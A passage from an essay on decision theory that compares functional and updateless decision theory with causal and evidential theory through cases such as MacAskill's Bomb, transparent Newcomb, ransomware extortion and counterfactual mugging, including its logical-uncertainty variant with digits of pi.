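The difference between academics and LessWrong writers is therefore not that the former assess acts and the latter assess dispositions. Meacham says explicitly that he takes decision theory to be an account of which *acts* one ought to perform, not of how one should reason. He is answering the causal decision theorist's question, and he gives nearly the same answer as FDT.

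### One moment or a whole life

Whether the traveller should pay may seem to depend on whether a theory of rationality applies to a person at a moment or to a person over time. Meacham illustrates the problem with a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve within two minutes. The first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to her, the next is worth 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting any given piece gets her a bit more apple and doesn't affect whether she takes infinitely many. Each acceptance therefore looks reasonable when she makes it, but she accepts every piece and ends up with −9, when she could have had 0 by declining them all.

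In *Reasons without Persons* (2015), Brian Hedden defends a "time-slice" view, on which what it is rational for someone to do now depends only on her present state of mind. Her earlier and later selves have no special authority over her, and her beliefs about them matter in the same way as her beliefs about other people. A bad sequence of choices then resembles a prisoner's dilemma among several people, in which each may choose rationally even though the result is regrettable. So at the cash machine, the traveller's earlier plan to pay gives her no more reason to pay than a stranger's plan would.

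Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) gives plans a larger role. People make plans because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate their activities from one day to the next. A plan is useless for this if they reconsider it at every opportunity, so a rational person leaves her plans alone unless she has a reason to reconsider them. But Bratman doesn't think she should always carry them out. When he later discussed Kavka's toxin puzzle, he denied that it is rational to drink the toxin once the money is settled. He thinks someone who planned to have one glass of wine should resist a second, because she will be glad afterwards if she kept to the plan and regret it if she didn't. By the same standard, the traveller may keep her $1,000 even if she planned to pay the driver, since she won't regret keeping it.

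So we can't settle the case by evaluating a person's whole life instead of a single moment. Bratman and McClennen both think that plans bind a person over time, but they disagree about whether she should pay. The time-slice view doesn't settle it either, because evidential and causal decision theorists can both accept it. Perhaps a follower of Meacham can too, if the agent's present state of mind includes her opinion of how likely everything was at the start.

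FDT doesn't depend on personal identity over time. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who values being fit, which would take a few dozen gym visits, at $1,000,000 and skipping any one visit at $1,000. They say a CDT agent always skips, because going today is neither necessary nor sufficient for going in future. This ignores habit, which would give a CDT agent a reason to go if today's visit made later ones more likely. An FDT agent sees that next week's decision will be just like this week's, so she expects to keep going if she goes today. She treats her later selves as Twinky treats her clone. She could agree with Hedden that they are like other people, provided they run her decision function.

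This also separates her reason for paying the driver from McClennen's. Suppose the traveller dies just after the driver agrees to take her, and a machine builds a duplicate of her in the passenger seat, with all her memories. The duplicate never made a plan in the desert, though she seems to remember making one. If she is resolute, she has to decide whether a plan someone else made can bind her. If she follows FDT, it doesn't matter who made the plan, because the driver judged the function she is now running. If that function's output were "don't pay", he would probably have driven away, and the machine would have had no one to copy.

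## Certain loss in the Bomb case

The traveller at the cash machine owes the driver her life, so gratitude may make paying him look reasonable. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which Gary Drescher published in 2006, has the same payoffs but gives the agent nobody to be grateful to. Box A holds $1,000 as before. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that she would take only box B on seeing both boxes full. The agent can now see into box B before choosing, and she sees that it contains the million.

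CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. When box B was opaque, the EDT agent took it alone because doing so was evidence that it was full, but now she can see that it is full. An FDT agent takes only box B. She compares the outputs her decision function could give for the input "both boxes are full". If the output is "one box", she finds the million 99% of the time and otherwise takes the $1,000 from box A, so she expects $990,010. If the output is "both boxes", she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

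Evidentialists like to ask causal decision theorists "Why ain'cha rich?", since people who take one box in the ordinary problem leave with more money. MacDermott and colleagues point out that evidentialists can be asked the same question here. If an EDT agent wore a blindfold and the predictor knew it, she would take one box and expect $990,000 instead of $11,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. A CDT agent would gain nothing from it, because she takes both boxes either way.

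The FDT agent gives up $1,000 but still leaves with the million that her way of deciding helped her get. Critics of FDT usually cite a case in which she loses everything and her way of deciding has gained her nothing.

### A bomb in plain view

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* presents a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to predict which box she would take, and he put a bomb in Left if and only if he predicted she would take Right. His error rate was one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴). He left a note saying that he predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

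The agent has a happy life and is the only person left in the universe. She knows that nobody will ever predict her choices again. She therefore has no reputation to protect and no future blackmailers to deter.

CDT and EDT agents take Right, while an FDT agent takes Left. She reasons that if her function's output for this input were "Left", it would also have been "Left" in the simulation, so the Left box would be empty and she would save $100. MacAskill considers FDT's recommendation much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT and EDT.

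MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain which state the world is in and what utility each act has, she should choose the act with the highest utility. This choice doesn't require probabilities, so he thinks every plausible decision theory should satisfy the principle. The agent in Bomb knows that taking Left means burning to death and taking Right means losing $100, so an FDT agent violates the principle by taking Left.

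One might reply that nobody is ever completely certain about the world. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever is part of her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty. But that principle can't be to ignore unlikely states, since it makes sense to insure a house against an unlikely fire. The agent has to weigh each unlikely state by its probability given what she now sees. The principle then amounts to the rule that she should maximise expected utility using her updated probabilities, which functional decision theorists deny.

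Schwarz admits that in his blackmail case neither side can prove its verdict "from neutral premises". Guaranteed Payoffs is not clearly neutral either, though it seems modest, because it treats certainty gained by looking in the box the same as certainty the agent had all along. Demski says a functional decision theorist could accept the principle for cases where the agent was certain all along. If she had known from the start that Left would contain a bomb whatever she was going to do, she would take Right.

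Another commenter on MacAskill's essay notes that the rescued traveller also violates Guaranteed Payoffs if she pays the driver. Vaniver, who worked at MIRI, gives a milder example. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin. If she loses, she owes $1 but can refuse to pay. If she wins, she gets $2, but only if the predictor predicts that she would have paid after losing. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents a bet on average. But once she has lost, she is certain that paying will cost her $1 and bring her nothing, so by Guaranteed Payoffs she should refuse. An agent who always follows the principle therefore never receives the $2.

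These examples give us some reason to doubt the principle, but we may react to them as we do because the gambler agreed to the bet and the traveller made a promise. The agent in Bomb agreed to nothing. One can also reject Guaranteed Payoffs without accepting that she should take Left. Gauthier (1994) proposed that an agent should carry out a plan only if she does better than if she had never adopted it. A plan to take one transparent box passes this test when she sees the million, but a plan to take Left fails it when she sees the bomb.

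### Before the prediction and after it

Suppose that burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing D dollars. Before the predictor studies her, she compares two policies for what to do if she sees a bomb in Left. If her policy is to take Left, there is a 1 in 10²⁴ chance that a bomb will be there and kill her. Otherwise, Left is empty and she pays nothing. If her policy is to take Right, she almost certainly sees a bomb and pays $100.

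| If she sees a bomb, she takes | Expected loss before the prediction | Loss once she sees the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Left | D ÷ 10²⁴ | D |
| Right | About $100 | $100 |

Before the prediction, taking Left is the better policy if D is less than 10²⁶, a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If she puts D at a billion dollars, the policy of taking Left costs her far less than a cent on average. At that value, Left would still be the better policy with a far less reliable predictor, as long as he made a mistake less than once in ten million times. After she has seen the bomb, the error rate no longer affects the calculation, and Right is better as long as D is more than $100.

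One commenter thinks the example exploits a bias about small risks of terrible outcomes. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid them $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine.

We can also make the predictor wrong 5% of the time. A policy of taking Left then costs $50 on average, and a policy of taking Right costs $95. One in twenty people who would take Left will find the fine there, and an FDT agent in that position pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100. This is much easier to accept than burning to death, but she still violates Guaranteed Payoffs. The horror of MacAskill's version therefore explains some of its force, but not the disagreement. Functional decision theorists also can't defend their view by saying that the case would rarely arise, because in this version it arises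 quite often.

### Does it matter how she got there?

Demski thinks anyone stating a decision problem should have in mind a "construction", a definite way in which agents come to face it. We should then judge agents by how well they deal with the whole construction, using the probabilities it supplies. In Bomb, these include the predictor's error rate, so taking Left is optimal. Demski says that objecting to Left because the agent has seen a bomb is like objecting to a gambling strategy because it sometimes loses.

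In a comment on a draft of MacAskill's essay, Demski said that FDT is meant to maximise expected utility according to the prior for the problem. MacAskill replied with an example. Suppose his prior was that he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but he has since tasted both and found he prefers hummus. Avocado is the better choice according to his prior, but he should obviously choose hummus.

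Demski answers that we should use the prior to judge policies. Suppose MacAskill initially thought he had a 70% chance of preferring avocado, and that eating the sandwich he prefers is worth 1 to him and the other 0. By his prior, "always have avocado" is worth 0.7 and "have whichever I turn out to prefer" is worth 1. The second policy is therefore the best by the prior, and since he turned out to prefer hummus, following it means having the hummus.

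A formula shows why this answer works for sandwiches and leads to a different result in Bomb. The value of a policy by the prior is

V(policy) = Σ P(observation | policy) × U(what she then does, given that observation)

where Σ adds up the products for all the observations she might make. In the sandwich case, the probability of each observation is the same whatever the policy. She can therefore maximise each product separately, which is the same as updating on what she observes. In Bomb, the probability of seeing a bomb depends on what she would do if she saw one. It is about 1 if she would take Right and 10⁻²⁴ if she would take Left. An updateless agent counts this difference even when the bomb is in front of her, and an agent who updates does not. MacAskill's sandwich example is therefore a good objection to choosing a single act by the prior, but not to choosing a policy by it.

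The comparison with gambling works less well, because a gambler who has lost usually has nothing left to decide, while the agent in Bomb does. Vaniver also compares critics of FDT to people who call passengers morons for boarding a plane that crashed. But if one of those passengers found a parachute as the plane went down, she would have no reason to leave it behind just because boarding had been a good bet. A functional decision theorist would agree, and add that Bomb is different because only people who would refuse the parachute could buy the cheap ticket. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the ticket price should still matter to her as the plane goes down.

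Demski also says that FDT "rejects" problems that are improbable by their own description. When an agent following FDT chooses her policy, she gives a weight of one in 10²⁴ to the possibility that she will see a real bomb if she is someone who would take Left. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the rarity of the case doesn't matter, because a theory of rational choice is at fault if someone who follows it chooses wrongly when she knows what will happen, though not if she is merely unlucky.

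The prior can lead to an even stranger result. Suppose the agent is sure that she isn't a simulation, and that she started with a one in a billion credence that the predictor was a fraud who put a bomb in everyone's box. If she is someone who would take Left, then on seeing a bomb she should be almost certain that he was a fraud, because fraud was a million billion times more likely than a mistake by a real predictor. She should then also be almost certain that the bomb would have been there whatever she was going to do. But if D is a billion dollars, taking Left costs her only about $1 on average by her prior, compared with about $100 for taking Right. If she judges policies by this prior, she takes Left and burns to death because of what a real predictor would have done, even though she is almost certain there wasn't one.

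Demski concedes that the two sides mean different things by a "decision problem". If we told an agent only that Left will kill her and that Right costs $100, CDT and EDT theorists would say she faced the same problem as in Bomb. A functional decision theorist would say it was a radically different problem, because it leaves out the predictor. Schwarz thinks how an agent came to face a choice usually has no bearing on what she should do.

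### Ransomware

Armstrong compares Bomb to a ransomware attack. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data, and the company can then pay $100 to recover it or refuse and take a large loss. A refusal also hurts the extortionist, who has wasted a hack and may attract the police, so he attacks and leaves a note only if he predicts that the company will pay. He therefore attacks companies that follow CDT, which pay, and spares those that follow FDT, except once in a trillion trillion times, when he misjudges one and it loses its data. Armstrong says his only addition to Bomb is the harm a refusal does to the extortionist, which gives the predictor a reason to spare people who would take Left.

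A real company has reason to adopt a policy of never paying because it has to think about future extortionists, but MacAskill's agent does not have to think about them. If we remove them from the company example, it becomes Schwarz's blackmail case, about which the two sides already disagree. Armstrong's comparison shows that the cases have the same structure, so someone who would refuse to pay a one-off ransom that nobody will hear about should also take Left, unless she can point to a relevant difference. The comparison doesn't show that she should refuse the ransom.

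Game theory doesn't settle this either. Game theorists represent a game as a tree of possible moves and often require a strategy to be best from every point in the tree, including points the player doesn't expect to reach. Refusing the ransom fails this requirement, since the company does better by paying after the attack. Demski accepts this description of the dispute and says that UDT drops the requirement, so a strategy only has to be best from the start. Armstrong says that critics of FDT judge the branch, meaning the situation the agent has ended up in, while defenders judge the policy. He doesn't claim that the defenders win the argument, and he doesn't think the word "rational" settles which side is correct.

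### "I may be the simulation"

MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw, and Wei Dai points out that this matters. Suppose the simulated agent saw an empty Left box. She would take it, as anyone would, and the predictor would then put no bomb in the real Left box. If the real agent still sees a bomb there, the predictor must have made his one mistake in a trillion trillion, and what she would do on seeing a bomb had no effect on his prediction. The best policy is then to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left contains a bomb. A UDT agent who sees the bomb therefore takes Right, which MacAskill also considers the correct choice.

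If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the predictor based his prediction on how she responds to one, and the disagreement returns. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity by stating that the predictor predicted what the agent would do if she saw a bomb in Left. The calculations above use the same assumption.

The real agent and the simulated one now see the same thing, so the agent may wonder which of them she is. One commenter argues that, given the predictor's error rate, she is almost certainly the simulation and should take Left so that the real box will be empty. The same commenter thinks she should take Right if the predictor didn't simulate her.

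This argument works only if the agent already expects to take Left. A CDT agent might not know whether she is the real agent or the simulation, and might care about the real agent as much as herself. If she expects to take Left, she is almost certain that she is the simulation, because the simulated agent sees a bomb and the real one almost never does. She then takes Left, because taking Right would cause the predictor to put a bomb in front of a real person who will probably take Left.

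But suppose that she expects to take Right. Then both the simulation and the real agent see a bomb, and she may think she is equally likely to be either one. If she is the simulation, taking Left saves the real agent $100. If she is real, taking Left kills her. She should therefore take Right unless burning to death is less bad for her than losing $200. Either choice is stable once she expects to make it. Uncertainty about who she is therefore doesn't replace the argument from the prior, because a functional decision theorist still has to compare the two policies as a whole to show that she should be someone who takes Left.

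Bentham's Bulldog has two other answers. The first is to stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent, who is conscious, knows she isn't the simulation. A commenter on MacAskill's essay had already suggested that perhaps any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must be conscious, which would rule this out. But the predictor might have studied her function in some other way, without running a detailed simulation. She would then have no reason to doubt that she is real, and an FDT agent would still take Left. The second answer is that a selfish simulation would have no reason to care whether the real agent saves $100.

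dxu's suggestion that someone who refuses to pay a blackmailer is probably merely hypothetical is a different argument, because it requires no simulation. dxu's underlying point is that some outcomes depend on what an agent would do in situations that never arise. This is true of both blackmail and Bomb, and Schwarz says that he can see what dxu probably means. But he finds no argument that it is relevant to rational choice. His reply that he is sure he is the real one also seems justified. A good enough simulation might look at a bomb and wonder whether it was real, but a person who doesn't exist can't look at anything.

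### Preferences about "me, here"

Wei Dai, who invented UDT, thinks selfish agents pose a problem for it. A selfish agent who sees the bomb may reason that if she is simulated, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her. She would therefore conclude that she should take Right. Dai calls this the intuitively correct answer and says a UDT agent can't reach it.

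A UDT agent's preferences rank complete histories of the world. A complete history might include a simulated woman taking Left and a real woman then finding an empty box, but it doesn't specify which of them is "me". Selfish people's preferences depend on that detail. Such preferences are self-centred, meaning that no description of the world can express them without a "you are here" marker.

A UDT agent can care less about some of her copies than about others. Even if she cared only about the real agent and gave the simulation no weight, she would still take Left, because she would still count the much more likely history in which the real agent finds an empty box. But her preferences can't change with what she sees, so seeing the bomb can't make her care only about the person looking at it.

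A commenter objected to Dai that before opening her eyes, even a selfish person would want to commit to taking Left. If so, she takes Right only because she failed to make a useful commitment. Dai accepted this, but imagined her replying that she didn't make the commitment, and that Right is rational given what she cares about. He didn't know how to answer her without showing that such preferences are wrong. The commenter agreed that she would be rational to take Right, and suggested that she could still adopt UDT from then on if she counted only people who had failed to commit and had seen the bomb. Dai replied that she would then be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way.

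The inventor of UDT therefore has no argument against someone with self-centred preferences who takes Right. He thinks people plausibly have such preferences, though he sees no point in giving them to an AI. This suggests that part of the dispute is about what the agent wants. MacAskill imagines an ordinary person who doesn't want to die, whereas UDT's defenders often imagine a designed agent.

But the disagreement remains for agents without self-centred preferences. Suppose the bomb would destroy a painting and leave the agent unharmed, and the predictor made his forecast without simulating anyone. The agent values the painting's survival for its own sake, at a billion dollars, and this preference can be described without mentioning which person she is. She sees the bomb next to the painting in the Left box. According to Guaranteed Payoffs, she should pay $100 and take Right. A UDT agent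 takes Left and destroys the painting, because a policy of taking Left would almost always have saved both the painting and the $100.

### The same box at the same moment

Both sides can accept the two calculations in the table. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) grants that in this specific situation the agent could easily save her life by paying $100, but adds that people who would take Left almost never get into the situation. MacAskill can say that a disposition to take Left was the better one to have while the predictor was studying the agent, as he does about the hitchhiker.

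MacAskill assesses an act and FDT assesses the output of a function, but this difference explains less of their disagreement about Bomb than it might seem to. Demski points out that MacAskill's own global version of CDT can also assess the output of an algorithm for the inputs in Bomb. The best output is then "Left", because changing the output also changes what the predictor finds when he runs the same algorithm.

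We can also assess her decision rule given that she has seen a bomb. Following the rule "take Left" then burns her, so "take Right" is the better rule. MacDermott and colleagues find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a rule gives a different result from choosing an act once we condition on the observation. They suggest that all the theories they compare may be best understood as ways to evaluate rules, with or without taking the current observation into account.

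The verdicts therefore agree once we fix which probabilities to use. By the test set out at the start, MacAskill and Demski seem to be answering different questions. MacAskill asks which choice is best given that the bomb is there, and Demski asks which response to a bomb is best according to the prior probabilities. In a LessWrong discussion, one defender of FDT accepts this description and takes a position that MacAskill has no reason to dispute. The defender says he is asking which decision theory he would adopt beforehand, and that he would take Right if he ever faced the bomb.

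But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an FDT agent should choose the act with the best hypothetical result even if this means doing badly in the world she actually observes. Demski also defends taking Left as the right response to the bomb, and thinks the best policies should lead to the best acts. The two motoring journalists could settle their dispute by awarding two prizes, but the agent can take only one box. Specifying when she chooses doesn't settle whether the worlds without a bomb should still count at that moment. Functional decision theorists think they should and tell her to take Left, while MacAskill disagrees and tells her to take Right.

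## Paying for an outcome that did not happen in counterfactual mugging

People who would take Left in Bomb almost never see a bomb, so functional decision theorists can say that the policy protects nearly everyone who has it. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a case in which they can't say this. A predictor has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and he asks the agent for $100. He tells her that if the coin had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he predicted that she would pay on tails. She knows he is honest and reliable. She had never heard of the game before the toss, and she will never meet him again.

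| If he asks for $100, she | Heads | Tails | Expected gain before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the coin toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After the coin has landed tails, paying loses the player $100. If she had known about the game in time, she could have signed a contract that would cost her $1,000 if she refused to pay, but she heard about it too late.

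A CDT agent updates on the coin and refuses to pay, because paying would cause her to lose $100 and gain nothing. An EDT agent also refuses. Paying would be evidence that the predictor would have rewarded her after heads, but she already knows that the coin landed tails. A UDT agent pays, because the better policy includes paying.

In the hitchhiker, blackmail and Bomb cases, the agent's policy affects how likely she is to face the choice. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor asks everyone for $100 after tails, so payers and refusers face the choice equally often. The predictor has made no mistake about either group and could even be infallible, so nobody can object that an agent like her would probably not be there. Her policy changes only what she would have received after heads, which makes this a purer test of updatelessness than Bomb.

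As in Newcomb's problem, we have to assume that the predictor doesn't simulate the agent in detail. Otherwise even a CDT agent might pay, in case she is the simulation.

### How an updateless agent chooses

A UDT agent compares two policies, paying when asked and refusing when asked. She works out what each policy yields if the coin lands heads and if it lands tails, gives each result its prior probability of one half, and chooses the policy with the higher average. Then she looks at the coin and does what that policy prescribes for the result. If the coin landed tails, she doesn't compare the policies again with heads ruled out.

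The agent who pays still believes that the coin landed tails. If someone offered her an ordinary bet on the coin, she would bet on tails, because the best policy for such bets is to choose the side she sees.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai writes the case as a short computer program. The agent starts with $100. With the coin labelled as in Nesov's version, the program runs her algorithm after tails and subtracts $100 if the output is "give $100". After heads, it runs the predictor's forecast of the same algorithm and adds $10,000 if the forecast is "give $100". If the forecast is accurate, paying leaves her with an average of 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, and refusing leaves her with $100. Paying is still better with a less accurate forecast, as long as it raises the chance of a "give $100" forecast by more than one percentage point.

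Dai's algorithm never sets the probability of the heads branch to zero. It can leave a branch out of the calculation only if its output makes no difference there. He uses an urn of five red and five white balls to show that such an agent can still learn. The agent draws the balls one at a time. Before each draw, she states the probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores her prediction. She gets the best average score by stating the proportion of red balls among those left, so she says 1/2 before the first draw and 4/9 if the first ball is red, as she would if she had updated. As in MacAskill's sandwich example, updating gives the same result because no payoff depends on what she would do after a different observation. In counterfactual mugging, however, her reward after heads depends on what she would do after tails.

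### Dependence and updating

Theories of choice can therefore differ on which connections between the agent's choice and the world should count (causal effects, evidence, or dependence on the output of her decision function). Separately, they can differ on whether she should update on what she sees before choosing.

| Connections that count | She updates, then chooses an act | She chooses a policy by her prior |
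|---|---|---|
| Causal effects | CDT | Updateless CDT, the causal version of Meacham's theory |
| Evidence | EDT | Updateless EDT, the evidential version of Meacham's theory |
| Output of her decision function | TDT | UDT, FDT |

In Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, CDT recommends a different choice from the two theories below it in the middle column. In counterfactual mugging, if the predictor studied the agent herself, she refuses to pay under every theory in the middle column and pays under every theory in the last column.

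The updateless theories can differ on whether she should pay, depending on the predictor's method. Suppose he tests her for a gene that most payers have and most refusers lack, rather than studying her. If she doesn't know whether she has the gene, she pays under updateless EDT, because a policy of paying is evidence that she has it. She refuses under updateless CDT and UDT, because her policy doesn't cause the gene, and the gene isn't an output of the function that determines her policy. Now suppose he studied a copy of her that someone else had built from the same code. She pays under UDT and updateless EDT, but refuses under updateless CDT, because her decision doesn't affect the copy.

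Academic philosophers have argued about causes and evidence since the 1970s. They have also discussed updating, but mostly in a separate literature on binding and plans, to which McClennen and Meacham contributed. A commenter on Nesov's post notes that an academic philosopher, Korff, also came up with counterfactual mugging. In the standard versions of both CDT and EDT, the agent updates, so most of the academic dispute over Newcomb's problem is about the middle column.

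LessWrong writers added the functional row and moved to the last column at about the same time, so it is easy to aim an objection at the wrong part of their view. The objection that FDT agents must suppose something mathematically impossible applies to the functional row. Someone who accepts updateless EDT can avoid it. She needs only conditional probabilities, so she can pay the predictor without believing anything about algorithms. The objection that an agent shouldn't burn to death when she can see the bomb applies to the last column, so the updateless evidentialist has to answer it just as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

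### A second predictor

The figure of $4,950 depends on a prior, and it isn't obvious which one to use. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would *refuse* to pay the first. He asks her nothing and offers her no choice. Suppose that she will meet the second predictor with probability p and otherwise the first. A policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. (Another commenter gets 9/29, or 31%, by treating the $100 as $1,000.)

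An updateless agent could reply that only the first of the two predictors is standing in front of her, but she would then have to explain why she may update on which predictor has appeared and not on how the coin landed. If she chooses by the prior she had before either appeared, she has to consider what both would do.

Others reply that a third predictor might reward people who would pay, and that the possibilities roughly cancel out. Perhaps they do, but then the case for paying depends on a judgement about how common each kind of predictor is. This doesn't refute UDT, since every theory relies on probabilities. However, a CDT or EDT agent who has met the first predictor can ignore the second, while a UDT agent must always take the second into account.

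### Reasons to pay after tails

One commenter defends paying by asking the agent to imagine that the coin had landed heads and the predictor had told her he would have given her $10,000 if she had been someone who would pay. She would certainly wish she were that sort of person. But as in the hitchhiker case, someone who updates will deny that a reason to *have been* a payer is a reason to pay now.

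Another commenter compares the case to a lottery. While the agent is out, her friend Bob spends $100 of his own money to buy her one of the last two tickets, one of which will win $10,000. Bob's ticket loses, and he later asks her for the $100. Several people say they would pay him. However, Bob is a friend who did her a favour, and she may want him to do it again. He would presumably also have given her the winnings without asking whether she would have repaid him for a losing ticket. The example shows that people accept debts from good bets they lost, but fairness and friendship can explain why.

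Yudkowsky has suggested that most people would pay if predictors like this one were a regular part of life. But in such a world, a CDT agent would also have a reason to become known as a payer. Nesov removes that reason by making the offer a one-time event.

#### Loyalty to an earlier self

McClennen's resolute chooser carries out a plan she made earlier, but the player here made no plan before the toss because she hadn't heard of the game. Perhaps she should still pay out of loyalty to her earlier self, but that loyalty would have to be to a plan she *would* have made if someone had explained the game to her.

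People usually drop such plans when they learn something new. Someone who would have planned a picnic needn't go if it rains. Here, however, her earlier self would have considered tails and still wanted to pay, so the result of the toss doesn't show that she overlooked anything. This makes the appeal to loyalty stronger than it first looks. Even so, she should refuse by the test Gauthier proposed in 1994, because paying leaves her $100 worse off than if she had never had such a plan. UDT also requires a machine switched on after the toss to pay, and loyalty gives that machine no reason to do so because it has no earlier self.

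#### Concern for other possible worlds

Dai's theory can represent an agent who cares about what happens in worlds other than her own. She might then pay $100 in the tails world so that someone very like her receives $10,000 in the heads world.

Making the game symmetrical gives her a reason to pay that doesn't depend on caring about other worlds, but it doesn't show that she should be updateless. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if he predicts that she would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 in the actual world however the coin lands, and someone who always refuses gains nothing. An EDT agent who has seen heads will treat her own payment as evidence that she would have paid after tails, so she pays even though she updates. In Nesov's version, by contrast, the only winnings are in a world that she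 knows isn't actual.

#### Belief that the other worlds are real

She may find it easier to care about the heads world if she thinks it exists. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, both results of a quantum coin toss occur, in different branches. Nesov excludes this reason for caring by stipulating that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches.

In his founding post, Dai considers a larger set of worlds, the Level IV multiverse proposed by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Dai suggests that a general decision theory should assume this setting by default, because we can't rule out Tegmark's proposal and because we might care about mathematical structures directly, whether or not they exist physically. He therefore allows an agent to care about the heads world whether or not it believes that world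 exists.

If the heads world is real, the case is much like a dilemma between two copies, and to justify paying, the agent needs both concern for her counterpart and a connection that isn't causal. Suppose she cares about her counterpart as much as about herself. When she sees tails, she learns which world she is in, but her counterpart still exists. An EDT agent now pays even though she updates, because paying is evidence that her counterpart has received $10,000. A CDT agent still refuses, because she can't affect another world. An agent who cares only about herself refuses under either theory, however many worlds there are.

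In 2026, LessWrong writers argued about whether updatelessness requires a claim of this kind. One side gave the example of an AI that someone blackmails as soon as it is created, before it can commit to anything. They argued that the AI could have a reason to refuse if other branches of reality exist, or if it might itself be only a step in somebody's reasoning. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has said that he isn't sure whether he is thinking about worlds that don't exist, or whether he doesn't exist and somebody in a real world is thinking about him. The same side argued that caring about other worlds without believing in them is a formal trick, since people only care about what feels real to them in some way.

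The other side replied that a theorist can assess acts by whether they belong to the best policy. A CDT agent also considers acts that she won't perform, and she doesn't have to believe in a world where she performs them. Similarly, people use probabilities without believing that every possibility occurs somewhere. One defender compared the updateless agent to a poker player who rolls a die to decide whether to fold and then folds because of the result. That comparison is weak, because in equilibrium a player randomises only between moves that she expects to do equally well, so she gives up nothing by following the roll.

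The second side is right that we can state UDT without saying which worlds exist. But when a CDT agent considers acts she won't perform, she does so to find out what she can still get. The agent who has seen tails knows she can't get the $10,000, so she needs some reason to count it. If she doesn't care about other worlds, the only reason left is that paying was the best policy by her prior. That is a claim about what makes a choice rational, and a causal decision theorist can reject it whatever he believes about other worlds.

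Nesov was unsure whether humans should pay, and said in a comment on his follow-up post that he had changed his mind more than once. He thought that an AI acting on fixed human preferences should pay, but that a human brain might change its preferences when it learns how the coin landed and stop caring about the other result. In the meantime, he trusted the theory as the better standard.

### A coin made of mathematics

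The follow-up, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, replaces the coin with a digit of pi. The predictor says that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8, which is even, and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, he would have paid $10,000 to anyone he predicted would pay the $100 if it were even. Before the agent knows the digit, she may think odd and even are equally likely, so the expected payoffs are the same as with the coin.

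But not even Tegmark's multiverse contains a world in which that digit is odd. Someone who pays after an ordinary coin toss because she believes the heads world exists therefore has no similar reason to pay here. To justify paying, she has to count a benefit that was never possible, although she once thought it was.

It is also unclear what the predictor is predicting. Nesov supposes that the agent's strategy is a line of code that pays $100 if the digit is odd. The 10,001st digit is 5, so if the predictor asks about that digit and runs the code unchanged, the code pays. To find out what the agent would do if the digit were even, the predictor has to replace the test "is the digit odd?" with "false" and run the altered code, which doesn't pay.

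With an ordinary coin, the predictor makes a similar change to a single variable that records how the coin landed. The agent's knowledge of a digit may instead come from a calculation spread across her whole program, which she may have written in some obscure way. Nesov thinks the meaning of the question determines which part to change. A commenter asks what the agent would do if 1 were even, and says this has no objective answer because the result depends on how the predictor's code makes the change. Nesov accepts that this change would be much harder, since so much of what the agent knows involves the number 1, but he thinks it is the same kind of change.

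The predictor could ask what she would do if someone *told* her that the digit was even. That question has a clear answer, which he can find by running her on that input. But the difficulty returns if she checks the digit herself. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) points out that if the digit is really odd, she will discover this when she checks. There is then no fact about what she would have done after verifying that it was even, unless we imagine that she made a mistake in her calculation.

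Martín Soto, who has worked on the problem with Demski, explains why a predictor can't easily avoid this. With a physical coin, the predictor can give the agent's algorithm a different observation, and the resulting situation is consistent. With a digit of pi, he also has to falsify any calculation of the digit that the agent makes in her head. Soto says that nobody has a principled way to identify which part of her computation works out the digit. Some LessWrong writers answer that such a part obviously exists, and that she should pay if the predictor edits it. That may be true of a program with a labelled step for the digit, but nobody knows how to find that step in a neural network or a human brain, and different ways of editing it may lead to different predictions.

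Dai suggests in a comment on Nesov's follow-up that an agent could pay without believing that mathematics might have been different. If the predictor edits her code and runs it, she can't tell whether she has worked out the real digit or is the edited version, made to reach a false result. She should therefore act as though she doesn't know the digit. This is the simulation argument again, and it fails if the predictor can predict her choice without running her code.

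### How much arithmetic to forget

An agent who chooses by her prior about mathematics must also decide how ignorant that prior should be. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes someone who has to write a decision algorithm before she knows whether the millionth digit of pi is even. She gives each possibility a probability of one half, so she wants the algorithm to pay even if it later has a proof that the digit is even.

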